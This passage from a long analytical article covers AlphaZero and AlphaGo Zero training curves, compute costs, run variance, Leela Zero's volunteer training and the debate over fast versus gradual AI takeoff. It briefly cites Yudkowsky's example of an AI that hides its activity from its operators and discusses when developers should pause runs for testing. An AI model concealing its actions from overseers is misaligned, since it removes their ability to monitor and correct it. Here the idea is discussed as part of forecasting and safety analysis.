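Yamashita asked whether the new numbers were a typing error. That is unlikely, because they are consistent with each other. If 5,000 chips each played one game at a time and took 200 milliseconds per move, 140 million games in 13 days works out to an average of 200 moves per game, which is plausible for Go. At the run's average pace, 74,000 steps would take 33 hours, close to the paper's 30 hours. Yamashita also noticed that the curves for Go and shogi had changed slightly, while the chess curve looked the same. The later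 Go figures probably describe a new run.

The most likely reason for the longer time is that AlphaZero did not use board symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of each position, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight. AlphaZero was meant to work for any game, and rotating a chess board changes the position because pawns move in only one direction, so DeepMind left the extra versions out. Without them, a program needs about eight times as many games to produce the same amount of data. The later run had 6.7 times as many games as the earlier one and took 9.2 times as long, both close enough to eight to suggest a connection.

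Silver and colleagues had already written in the preprint that AlphaZero didn't use symmetries, which counts against this explanation. The change in symmetry could account for the difference between the two runs only if the preprint's description of its Go run was wrong. The main text of the 2018 paper doesn't comment on the change. DeepMind could also have decided to generate more games per step for some other reason.

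Symmetry would explain the extra hours but not why the later run needed fewer than half as many steps. That may partly be because its training data were more varied. Training draws 2.9 billion positions over 700,000 steps, or about 137 from each game in the earlier run and 20 in the later one. Positions from the same game resemble one another, so the later network probably learned more from each batch.

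The learning rate also changed. In the preprint, all three games started at a rate of 0.2, and DeepMind cut it tenfold three times. The settings for the 2018 paper come from a post in *Alphazero news*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, by matthewlai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind. In chess and shogi the cuts came at 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps, but Go started at 0.02. If the 2017 Go run also had its first cut at 100,000 steps, it overtook AlphaGo Lee 65,000 steps after that cut. The 2018 run overtook AlphaGo Lee 74,000 steps after it started. The similarity suggests that the earlier network learned little of lasting use in its first 100,000 steps, although DeepMind published no experiment that changed only the learning rate.

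### More games, similar final strength

The later network was hardly stronger, although its training included 119 million more games. In the preprint, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In the 2018 paper, it won 61% of games against the same version. Those scores correspond to leads of 70 and 78 Elo points, and the error on the first is much larger than the difference between them. The comparison is rough because the thinking times differed, but a forecaster who expected strength to rise with the number of games would have predicted a clear gain. The two runs had the same number of training steps and, probably, the same network size.

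The longer run did not set a record in Go either. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, Uberdude worked out that AlphaZero's opponent was the smaller, 20-block AlphaGo Zero, and put that program at about 4,350 on DeepMind's scale. Adding 78 points gives AlphaZero about 4,430, which Uberdude rounded up to 4,500. Both figures are well below AlphaGo Master (4,858) and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero (5,185).

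The 2017 version of AlphaZero, described in the preprint, used about as many search simulations as AlphaGo Zero to reach the same milestone, though it took eight hours instead of 36. At an even pace, AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.45 million games by hour 36, with 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaZero had played about 5 million by hour 8, with 800 per move. The totals are about equal if the games were equally long. The 2018 version needed three times as many simulations. The milestones aren't exactly equivalent, because DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints at 0.4 seconds per move and AlphaZero's at one second.

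A time of "hours to superhuman" therefore combines the speed of learning with several choices that DeepMind made about the run.

### From hours to device-years

A device-year is one chip running for one year, or 8,760 hours. Multiplying the hours to each milestone by the 5,000 self-play chips, and dividing by 8,760, gives the following amounts of self-play. The last column shows how long the same work would take on 27 of these chips if it divided perfectly:

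| Milestone | Time on 5,000 chips | Device-years | Time on 27 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmo (shogi) | 2 hours | 1.1 | 15 days |
| Stockfish (chess) | 4 hours | 2.3 | 31 days |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go, 2017 run) | 8 hours | 4.6 | 2 months |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go, 2018 run) | 30 hours | 17 | 7½ months |

The complete runs used 5.1 device-years for chess, 6.8 for shogi, and 19 or 178 for Go, depending on the version.

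All of the self-play chips were first-generation TPUs. Silver and colleagues describe one as about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card of that period, at running a finished network. In principle, anyone with 27 such cards could have repeated the climb past Stockfish in about a month. That count excludes the second-generation TPUs that updated the network, which numbered 64 according to the preprint and 16 according to the later paper. It also excludes the work of finding good settings, most of which AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero.

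Self-play divides well among chips because the games don't depend on one another. On 27 chips, the network would need one update about every nine seconds to make 300,000 in a month, which is easy to arrange. Speeding the run up by adding chips is much harder because each update has to wait for the one before. The actual run made about 21 updates a second, each on 4,096 positions. For the run to finish in 24 minutes with 50,000 chips playing games, the machines that trained the network would have had to make more than 200 updates a second.

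The number of chips affects how much warning an observer would get, even though the curve is the same when plotted in device-years. Someone who checked the ratings daily would see about 30 of them before the program overtook Stockfish if it trained on 27 chips. With 5,000 chips, they would see a program that played at random one day and a fully trained one the next.

### How well repeated runs agreed

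The claim that AlphaZero performed similarly in every run is based on a supplementary chart to the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues. The chart plots a separate curve for each chess run, and it is the main published evidence on whether self-play training at this scale produces similar curves from run to run.

The main text doesn't give the number of runs, their length or the spread between their ratings, and a forecaster would need the spread most. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish grew by an average of 10 to 20 points an hour after hour four, reaching between 52 and 100 points by hour nine. At that rate, a second run that was 20 points weaker would overtake Stockfish one or two hours later, though the delay would be shorter if the slope were steeper just before the crossing. The two curves could still look almost the same on a chart that covers thousands of points.

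Repeating a chess run would also have taken far less compute than repeating a Go run. Each complete chess run took 5.1 device-years, so DeepMind could have done about 35 of them with the compute it used for the 13-day Go run. The two published Go runs partly substitute for a repeat, since they finished at similar strength against the same opponent, but their settings differed, so they can't show how much luck alone would have changed the milestone. Both papers put the chess milestone at 300,000 steps, but Yamashita's remark that the chess curve looked unchanged suggests that they show the same run, so the match shouldn't count as a replication.

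For MuZero, the successor that had to learn a model of how each game works, DeepMind published the spread. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports ten separate training runs on each of five Atari video games. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run finished from the average:

| Game | Mean final score of ten runs | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Score in the main results |
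|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 747 | 230 | 31% | 864 |
| Gravitar | 10,339 | 4,790 | 46% | 6,683 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210,060 | 15,521 | 7% | 243,401 |
| Q*bert | 237,394 | 193,266 | 81% | 72,276 |
| Seaquest | 806,234 | 330,129 | 41% | 999,977 |

Scores were fairly repeatable across runs in Ms. Pac-Man but not in Q*bert, where the score in the paper's main results is less than a third of the average over the ten runs. The testing method may have differed between the two sets of scores, but the main result alone would have given a reader a poor idea of what another run would produce.

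These percentages can't be compared directly with differences in Elo. An Atari score can double because the program survives twice as long, but Elo has no fixed zero, so doubling a rating has no meaning. Whether the program would beat a human was also more predictable than its score. The human reference score in Q*bert is 13,455, and even the low score in the main results is five times that. The outcome was less certain in Gravitar, where the average is only about one and a half standard deviations above the human score of 3,351, so an unlucky run could have finished near human level.

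Self-play may have made training on the board games more repeatable. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and every game ends with a result to learn from. In an Atari game, one run may miss a way to earn points that other runs happen to find. In an extreme case, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero's average score was zero. No published experiment compares how much runs vary with and without self-play, so the low spread in AlphaZero's chess runs is a reason to expect agreement in other self-play runs, but not in reinforcement learning generally.

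### The chess run after one hour

After one hour of chess training, AlphaZero had completed about 78,000 training steps and 4.9 million games. It took another three hours to overtake Stockfish, which amounts to two more doublings of training time.

The program was improving quickly at this stage, and the observer would have had to guess when it would slow down. Between hour four and hour nine, training time grew by a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 doublings, and AlphaZero gained at most about 100 points on Stockfish, or 85 points per doubling. The early curve must have been much steeper, because at that rate AlphaZero would have been only about 670 points behind Stockfish after one minute, when the network had been through some 1,300 updates and could barely play.

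Suppose that AlphaZero was 400 Elo points behind Stockfish after one hour (an invented figure, since neither paper prints the rating). To draw level at hour four, it had to gain 200 points per doubling of training time. A forecaster who extended that trend to hour nine would have predicted a lead of about 234 points, two to four times the lead in the matches. A line fitted to the first hour alone would probably have been steeper, and so would have predicted that AlphaZero would overtake Stockfish earlier than it did and finish with too large a lead.

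Cuts to the learning rate can make an early forecast too low. At a high rate, the network's weights keep overshooting good values. After a cut they can settle, and the network's strength often jumps. At the run's average pace, the first cut in chess came after about 1 hour 17 minutes. An observer at hour one would have seen no cuts, and if the curve had begun to level off by then, they could not have told from the ratings that a jump might be minutes away.

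In both chess and shogi, AlphaZero overtook its opponent close to a cut in the learning rate. It passed Stockfish at 300,000 steps, the same step as the second cut in the settings posted by matthewlai, and it passed Elmo at 110,000 steps, about ten minutes after the first cut. The published step counts are rounded, and two cases could be a coincidence. But if the cuts did help AlphaZero overtake its opponents, DeepMind's engineers partly determined the timing when they wrote the schedule, and a forecaster would have learned more from that schedule than from the first hour of ratings. If the engineers had made the second chess cut at 200,000 steps, AlphaZero might have overtaken Stockfish more than an hour earlier, though it might also have ended up weaker.

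By hour five, progress against Stockfish had slowed, and an observer would have had trouble telling why. The network might have reached the limit of what its size allowed, the low learning rate might have been holding it back, or it might have been improving in ways that draws hid. The last cut to the learning rate came at about 6 hours 25 minutes. AlphaZero gained at most 100 points between hours four and nine, so that cut can't have had a large effect on the rating. Some of the gain may not have come from training, because the matches allowed more time per move than the games used for the curves, and AlphaZero made better use of extra time than Stockfish did.

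Games from unbalanced openings could have helped to separate these explanations. Silver and colleagues played one such match from the opening positions used in the 2016 computer championship. They noted that many of these positions favour one side, which led to more losses for both programs. If DeepMind had rated the checkpoints from hours four to nine on such positions, fewer games would have ended in draws, and any improvement hidden by the draws would have been easier to see.

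## The argument over sudden capability, 2017 to 2025

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument about whether AI will overtake people gradually or suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Scott Alexander summarises the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected many inventors to build advanced AI piece by piece over decades, much as earlier inventors had industrialised the economy. Yudkowsky expected AI to far exceed human ability within a few hours to a few years of the first human-like systems. He calls this "foom", and others call it a fast takeoff.

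Both sides later used Go and chess programs as evidence, and they often argued at cross purposes because they had different curves in mind.

### Three curves for the same game

A chart of progress in Go can show one network during training, the successive systems of one developer, or the best program in the world each year. These curves rise at very different speeds:

| Series | Each point is | Climb | Time |
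|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | a checkpoint | AlphaGo Zero, from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level | 36 hours |
| One developer | a finished system | DeepMind, from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero (2,041 Elo points) | about 18 months |
| The whole field | the best program of the day | from human beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |

The figure for the whole field comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. The group dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

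The ratings of DeepMind's own Go programs rose surprisingly steadily. Its best program gained about 119 points a month between the Fan Hui match in October 2015 and the Lee Sedol match in March 2016. It gained 112 a month from then until AlphaGo Master's online games in January 2017, and 109 a month from then until April, when the team submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper. Extending the line through the first two systems gives a rating of 4,929 for January 2017, which is 71 points too high. No outsider could have made that prediction at the time, because the ratings come from a tournament that DeepMind reported in October 2017. The steadiness may also be partly luck. There are only four systems, the dates are those of matches and a paper submission, and the submitted version of the paper may not have included the forty-day run.

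*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, raises the questions of whether there was a sudden jump within DeepMind itself and how good its second-best attempt was. These ratings show no obvious jump among the finished systems. They leave out the designs that DeepMind abandoned, so the second question remains open.

### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's reply

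In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had doubted that an AI system's basic design, or architecture, matters as much as accumulated knowledge of each subject and specialised parts made by many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors and discarded the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead of everyone else, which should be difficult if progress depends on parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought rivals lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

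His argument about speed draws on two of the three series. He writes that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human learning in three days, which describes a single training run. He also writes that within two years Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. This second claim describes the whole field and is better evidence for his view, because it includes the time researchers spent improving the programs' design.

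The essay also implies that the range of human ability is narrow, so that a program which reaches the bottom of it will soon pass the top. The range's apparent width depends on which series is used, since one network crossed it in a day and a half while the field took three decades. In a later online discussion, one participant estimated the width in terms of computation. They guessed that about ten handicap stones separate an unusually weak but well-trained player from the best human, and that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's is worth about one stone. On these guesses, crossing the range takes ten doublings, which make a network about a thousand times larger. A developer who could make that increase in one step would cross the range at once, while one who doubled the network every year would need a decade.

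Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He admitted that he had bet against such rapid progress and lost money. His original case for foom relied on an AI that improves itself, and he took AlphaGo as a sign that very fast gains are possible even without self-improvement. But his theory had not led him to predict AlphaGo.

Hanson replied that he had never denied rapid progress in narrow areas. He argued that foom depends on whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, and he thought progress averaged over all areas had been slow. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool with superhuman results, like the many that computer science already had, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He thought most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that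 managing the complexity is the hard part.

Hanson's position allows design to matter a great deal within a single tool. DeepMind's comparison of four networks, in which better design added about 1,200 Elo points, is therefore compatible with both views. When a reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of parts with one simple method, Hanson answered that the world now had one more simple tool than before.

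This makes his view hard to test with board games, and he wrote that neither view can easily be proven wrong. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists big, lumpy innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance among the things that could change his mind. AlphaGo Zero looks like an example, but on a single task, and Hanson's argument is about systems that do many tasks.

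### Christiano's six months

In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that change would be gradual (Christiano, 2018). He predicted that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. He also argues that if investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, they would have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it.

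Christiano accepted that systems typically go from "really lame" to "really awesome" within days of training, but he called the training curve almost irrelevant to takeoff. He thought the important comparison was between a new system and the one its developer could have trained six months earlier.

The forty-day run of AlphaGo Zero supports his point. The program started from random play, and for the first 21 days it only reached levels of strength that earlier DeepMind programs had already reached. It then passed AlphaGo Master and gained another 327 points by day 40.

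Christiano's own comparison still makes progress in Go look fast. At DeepMind's average pace of 113 points a month, a new system would be about 680 points stronger than one from six months earlier and score 98% against it. Self-play probably inflates these ratings, but even half that gap would mean a score of 88%. His reply therefore rules out the training curve as evidence, but it doesn't show that progress between systems was slow.

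### When to pause and test

The training curve matters more to a developer who has to decide when to stop and test a system. If training continues during the tests, the results apply to an earlier version of the program.

Suppose that a program gains *g* points each time its training time doubles. The developer saves a checkpoint after *t* hours of training and spends *T* hours testing it. By the end of the test, the program in training has gained

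$$\Delta R = g\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{t}\right)$$

With a gain of 200 points per doubling and a test that takes eight hours, the results are:

| Checkpoint saved at | Gain during the test | Newer program's expected score against the tested one |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 634 points | 97% |
| Hour 4 | 317 points | 86% |
| Hour 24 | 83 points | 62% |
| Day 10 | 9 points | 51% |

The results of an eight-hour test are badly out of date if the test begins at hour 4 of a training run, but almost current if it begins on day 10. The delay is usually less serious early in a run, because the program is still reaching levels that existing systems have already reached. It becomes a problem when the program passes the best existing system with much of its training still ahead. AlphaZero passed Stockfish at hour 4 of a nine-hour run, so an eight-hour test started then would have produced results three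 hours after training finished.

The training curve therefore matters most when the new system will be much better than the last one. The developer can learn from Christiano's comparison how much of the improvement will be new, and from the curve how quickly it will happen. They can reasonably wait to test the finished system if the gap between systems is small, but if it is large, they need to pause the run at set points for testing. They should define those points by training steps or measured strength, because a schedule in hours that worked for one run could miss the whole improvement in another run with ten times as many chips.

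A rating alone may also be the wrong trigger. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can completely hide what it is doing from its operators. He wrote that an AI that can hide 95% of it will come first, but perhaps only two hours earlier. A smooth curve would be little help to a developer in that case unless they were measuring that ability and knew what level of it was dangerous.

### Jumps measured in years

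AI Impacts approached the dispute by comparing AI with other technologies. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), the group extends the past trend on some measure and calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate would equal a new result's lead over that trend. A chess program 600 points above the trend is a twelve-year jump if ratings had been rising by 50 points a year, but only a three-year jump if they had been rising by 200.

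The group considered jumps of more than about ten years' progress rare, and had confirmed around five when it wrote that page. A longer list by AI Impacts (2015), last updated in 2021, has ten events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. A list like this can't show how likely a jump is in any particular technology unless it also counts the technologies that had none.

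AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. The group's earlier page seems to describe the same event, but dates it to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years. Drawing the earlier trend takes judgement, even with a record as long and regular as this one.

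AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but it doubted whether anyone had previously put effort into that and did not investigate further. A large jump on a measure is easy to achieve and means little if nobody has been trying to improve on it. AI Impacts wrote that a substantial jump on a measure people had been working on would make it expect more jumps around AGI. Playing strength in Go is such a measure, because programmers had been working on it for decades.

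### Straight lines and explosions

The shape of a progress curve also depends on its vertical scale. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten had written on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for decades while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. He concluded that exponential improvement in the inputs to an AI system can produce slower improvement in its performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential growth.

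In January 2018 Felten answered them with an alternative rating that he called ExpElo. One version of it turns each Elo rating *R* into *X* = 10^(*R*/400). Player A's expected score against player B is then

$$p = \frac{X_A}{X_A + X_B}$$

This gives exactly the same predictions as the Elo formula, but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. Felten put the historical growth of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. The two scales show thirty years of that growth as follows:

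| Year | Elo gain since the start | ExpElo (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 |

On the Elo scale, each decade contributes a third of the gain. On the other scale, the last decade contributes 94% of it.

AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run changes shape in the same way. The finished program was 1,446 Elo points ahead of AlphaGo Lee. By day 21 it already had 1,119 points of that lead, or 77%, so its progress seems to be levelling off. On the exponential scale, with AlphaGo Lee set to 1, AlphaGo Zero was at about 627 on day 21 and 4,121 on day 40. Its lead on day 21 was only 15% of its final lead, so its progress seems to be taking off.

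Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. This suggests that nobody chose the scale to win this argument, but it doesn't show that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence. One reader replied that game results only put players in order, which would make the growth rate of any rating arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably true of chess, but said that other tasks have more natural measures, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

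The choice of scale matters much less for forecasting a date. If the old trend would have reached a certain rating in 2027, it would also have reached the matching ExpElo value in 2027. AI Impacts' measure has the same advantage because it converts a jump into years. A forecast can still go wrong if it extends a straight line on one scale when the data follow a straight line on the other.

Felten also expected growth in chess to stop soon on either scale, because no program can play better than perfectly. His argument starts with a player who makes a mistake in 1% of moves, in games of fifty moves. He estimated that half of that player's games would be free of mistakes. The player would break even in those games against a perfect opponent and would lose the rest at worst, for a score of at least 25%. A perfect player could then be at most about 200 points stronger. (If mistakes are independent,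 about 60% of the games would be free of them and the limit falls to about 145 points.)

Princeton CITP's post cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect chess play at a rating of around 3,600, and gives a guess of about 3,500 for AlphaZero. At 50 points a year, the remaining 100 points would take two years. A correspondence chess master disagreed in the comments, saying that AlphaZero's new style showed how far earlier programs had been from perfect. He suggested testing those programs on positions with seven or fewer pieces, for which databases of perfect play exist.

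### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the matter at length in online chats in autumn 2021. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how sharply AlphaGo had broken the trend. He first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule, then went back to the ratings and raised his estimate.

He estimated that Go programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year before DeepMind's work, and he put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was eleven years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years because DeepMind used more hardware during games, and a further amount because self-play inflates ratings at the top. This left seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was about ten.

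The result depends on the assumed trend. Christiano also described the earlier progress as one handicap stone a year, or 230 points by DeepMind's conversion. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero would be nine years ahead of the trend before any corrections, and seven after correcting for hardware. AI Impacts' threshold for a rare, large jump is about ten years of progress, so AlphaGo Zero can fall on either side of it depending on which trend is used.

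The historical record is also uneven. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* is based on games against people with known ranks. Its compiler warns that an event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, so a line through both results reflects much more hardware as well as better methods.

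Miles Brundage had made a similar point in 2016, in the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Extra hardware alone moved AlphaGo through a wide range of human skill levels, and other Go programs were already improving with deep learning before it appeared. He also found a successful forecast from 2011, when Hiroshi Yamashita, who later compared the two AlphaZero papers, extended the trend for the whole field and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Yamashita was off by one year. Brundage noted that progress slowed after the forecast, so an updated one would probably have given a later date.

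Yamashita's near miss is compatible with Christiano's figure of ten years. Yamashita predicted when a program would reach the level of the best humans, and AlphaGo did so roughly on time. Christiano measured how far DeepMind's programs then surpassed the best humans, which put them well above the old trend. Someone who had forecast only the superhuman milestone would have been roughly right about its date but unprepared for AlphaGo Zero.

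Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he asked what the chess record would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his chart of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

They also disagreed about how surprised people had been. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A commenter looked up the records and found forecasts of 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open the day before the first game, and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site. By then the forecasters knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

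### Whether AI will develop like computer Go

By this stage Christiano accepted that AlphaGo was a real jump. He attributed it to how few people had been working on Go. When a large, well-funded team took over from lone programmers, it found many improvements nobody had tried. He expected AI with large economic effects to come from crowded fields, where companies already spend heavily and easy improvements are found quickly.

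Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, which broke the trend in Go even though it used mostly existing techniques. He concluded that an earlier system can share nearly all of a later one's technology but have only a small part of its effect. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. One year's growth, from 5 to 15, results in a paper in a minor journal, while a later year's growth, from 66 to 200, transforms society.

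In November Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views on EfficientZero, a new successor to MuZero that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view. One outside estimate was that an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to reach the same level. Christiano guessed that efficiency had improved about fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold improvement was not far out of line. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had made a serious effort on the same problem and failed. Yudkowsky thought the work leading into AGI could likewise be in an area that had received little effort since an earlier prototype.

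Christiano treated his view as a set of probabilities, which allows for an occasional large jump. That is reasonable, but it means no single program could settle the argument. He said it would seriously challenge his view if a clever idea in an uncrowded field led to a big practical application of AI. He also agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did, the change would be extremely fast. He thought that path very unlikely, because large numbers of people would already be working on using AI to improve AI.

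### Zen and the missing years

The argument came up again in 2025, when a participant in an online discussion suggested that Go programs had gone "instantly" from useless training partners to opponents far beyond any human. Another commenter replied that the program Zen had reached amateur 5 dan in 2011, which made it stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists. They thought that by 2014 it was a useful partner even for players preparing to qualify as professionals. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year, but the commenter believed that Lee Sedol could still have beaten it then. Five months later, Lee won one of five games against a stronger version.

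Someone else in the thread quoted an older summary by Alexander, in which Go programs went from never having won an even game against a professional to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. The commenter agreed that this was accurate but said it leaves out 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as strong as the best amateurs, and so makes progress look more abrupt than it was. Zen's 5-dan rank gave observers about five years' warning before a program beat Lee Sedol, whereas the first win against a professional gave them only five months.

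## Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero: volunteer runs over months and years

Leela Zero was an open-source project that repeated AlphaGo Zero's training on volunteers' home computers. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started it in November 2017, and it ran until February 2021. In early 2018 another team adapted his code for chess as Leela Chess Zero. Both projects published ratings during training, so people made forecasts mid-run, and some of those forecasts can now be scored.

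### The estimate of 1,700 years

Soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Pascutto rebuilt its 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast consumer graphics card. A move with 1,600 simulations took 9.3 seconds, against 0.4 seconds at DeepMind. Assuming 200 moves per game, the 29 million games of the forty-day run would take

$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 9.3\ \text{seconds} \approx 1{,}700\ \text{years}$$

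Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, guessed that ten people might help, or 80 with a lot of luck, so the run would still take 20 to 170 years. He asked readers to tell him he had missed a factor of 100. The project's README, Leela Zero, repeats his estimate of 1,700 years and says volunteers working together will need less time. A blog post by Leela Chess Zero (2018) mentions the estimate alongside AlphaZero's four hours of chess training, but Pascutto calculated it for Go.

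Facebook's researchers, who built ELF OpenGo, arrived at a far smaller number. Tian, in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, puts the cost of 4.9 million games at 15.5 years on one GPU. The two estimates differ by a factor of 110:

| | Pascutto | Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Run | AlphaGo Zero, forty days | AlphaGo Zero, three days |
| Games | 29 million | 4.9 million |
| Network | 40 blocks | 20 blocks |
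| Time per game | 31 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Total on one device | 1,700 years | 15.5 years |

The number of games accounts for a factor of six and the size of the network for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about nine in speed. Pascutto sent positions to his GPU eight at a time, while Facebook's machines each played 32 games at once and used batches of 128, which makes better use of a GPU. Tian may also have used DeepMind's speed instead of timing a GPU, because 4.9 million games of 250 moves at 0.4 seconds per move come to exactly 15.5 years.

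Other programmers on the mailing list suggested starting smaller. A 20-block network of half the width would cut the computing time by a factor of eight, and Pascutto thought 400 simulations per move would be enough, which would cut it by another factor of four. Together they would reduce the estimate from 1,700 years to about 53. Pascutto added that if progress flattened out, the project could train a larger network on the games it already had.

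### How the volunteers' computers trained it

Each volunteer ran a program that fetched the current network from a server, played games with it and uploaded the games. The project trained new networks on these games. Each new network then played a match of about 400 games under AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule, also on volunteers' computers. On Pascutto's card, one such match with the full 40-block network would have taken more than eight days, while training the new network would have taken four and a half hours. Playing games was therefore the bottleneck, and hundreds of computers could share that work.

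Far more people joined than Pascutto had expected. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (24 May 2018), he said the number was usually over 500. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that about 500 people took part each day, with never fewer than 200 at once.

Pascutto said in the interview that he was sure the program had surpassed humans. If between 200 and 500 computers were running at any time, the project had used roughly 110 to 270 computer-years by then, at most about a sixth of his estimate. Beating humans is easier than matching the final AlphaGo Zero, and the small networks greatly reduced the computation needed. In January 2018 the project was still using a network with 5 blocks of width 64. By the KataGo paper's rule for computation, evaluating a position with that network takes 1/128 as much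 computation as with AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network.

The claim that Leela Zero had surpassed humans was the developer's judgement, not the result of a formal match. The program had beaten strong professionals on a Chinese Go platform, but Shine reports that it also made some very amateurish mistakes.

### Why the public graph rose too fast

The project's website showed a chained rating, which added up the gains from the promotion matches. By May 2018 this rating had risen about 11,000 points from random play, more than twice AlphaGo Zero's final rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's scale.

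In the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018), a Go player called Vargo tested part of the chain. He listed the eleven promotions between 22 April and 14 May. Multiplying the odds from those matches predicted that the last network would win 93% of its games against the one from before the first promotion. He played 100 games between them, and the last network won 78. The chain implied a gain of 456 Elo points, while the direct match gave 220, with a margin of error of about 85.

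Luck in the promotion matches could explain the whole difference. Another participant, moha, argued in *LZ's progression* that most networks that win more than 55% of the games in a promotion match have a true win rate of about 52%. Vargo's result fits an average win rate of about 53% per step. The networks may also have learned to exploit their immediate predecessors, and Vargo's match can't distinguish between the two explanations.

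ELF OpenGo, whose finished network Facebook released on 2 May, provided a check because its strength was fixed. The website nevertheless kept raising ELF's rating. As Uberdude explained in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* (2018), the site calculated ELF's rating by adding its lead over a recent Leela Zero network to that network's inflated rating. ELF's score against successive Leela Zero networks is a better guide:

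| Date (2018) | ELF's score | ELF's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | 93% | 449 |
| 9 May | 94.2% | 484 |
| About 20 May | 89.6% | 375 |
| 3 June | 86.2% | 318 |

Between the first two rows, Leela Zero gained about 150 points on its own graph but made no measurable progress against ELF. Between the last two, it gained 195 points on the graph and 56 against ELF. If each of those last two matches had 400 games, the margin of error on the 56 points is about 75, so the real gain was probably smaller than the graph showed.

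### Learning and intervention on the Leela Zero curve

The curve had several visible bends, and people caused most of them:

| When | What the curve did | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Rose very slowly for the first 800,000 games | A bug |
| Early January 2018 | Paused, then rose about 200 points | Ordinary learning by the 5-block network |
| Early May 2018 | Turned sharply upwards near 10,800 | ELF's games and a changed setting |
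| June 2018 | Slowed | Perhaps the limit of the 15-block network |
| Later in 2018 | Paused, then approached 12,000 | A 20-block network |
| Later still | Reached 13,400 after 11.4 million games | Probably larger networks and their games |

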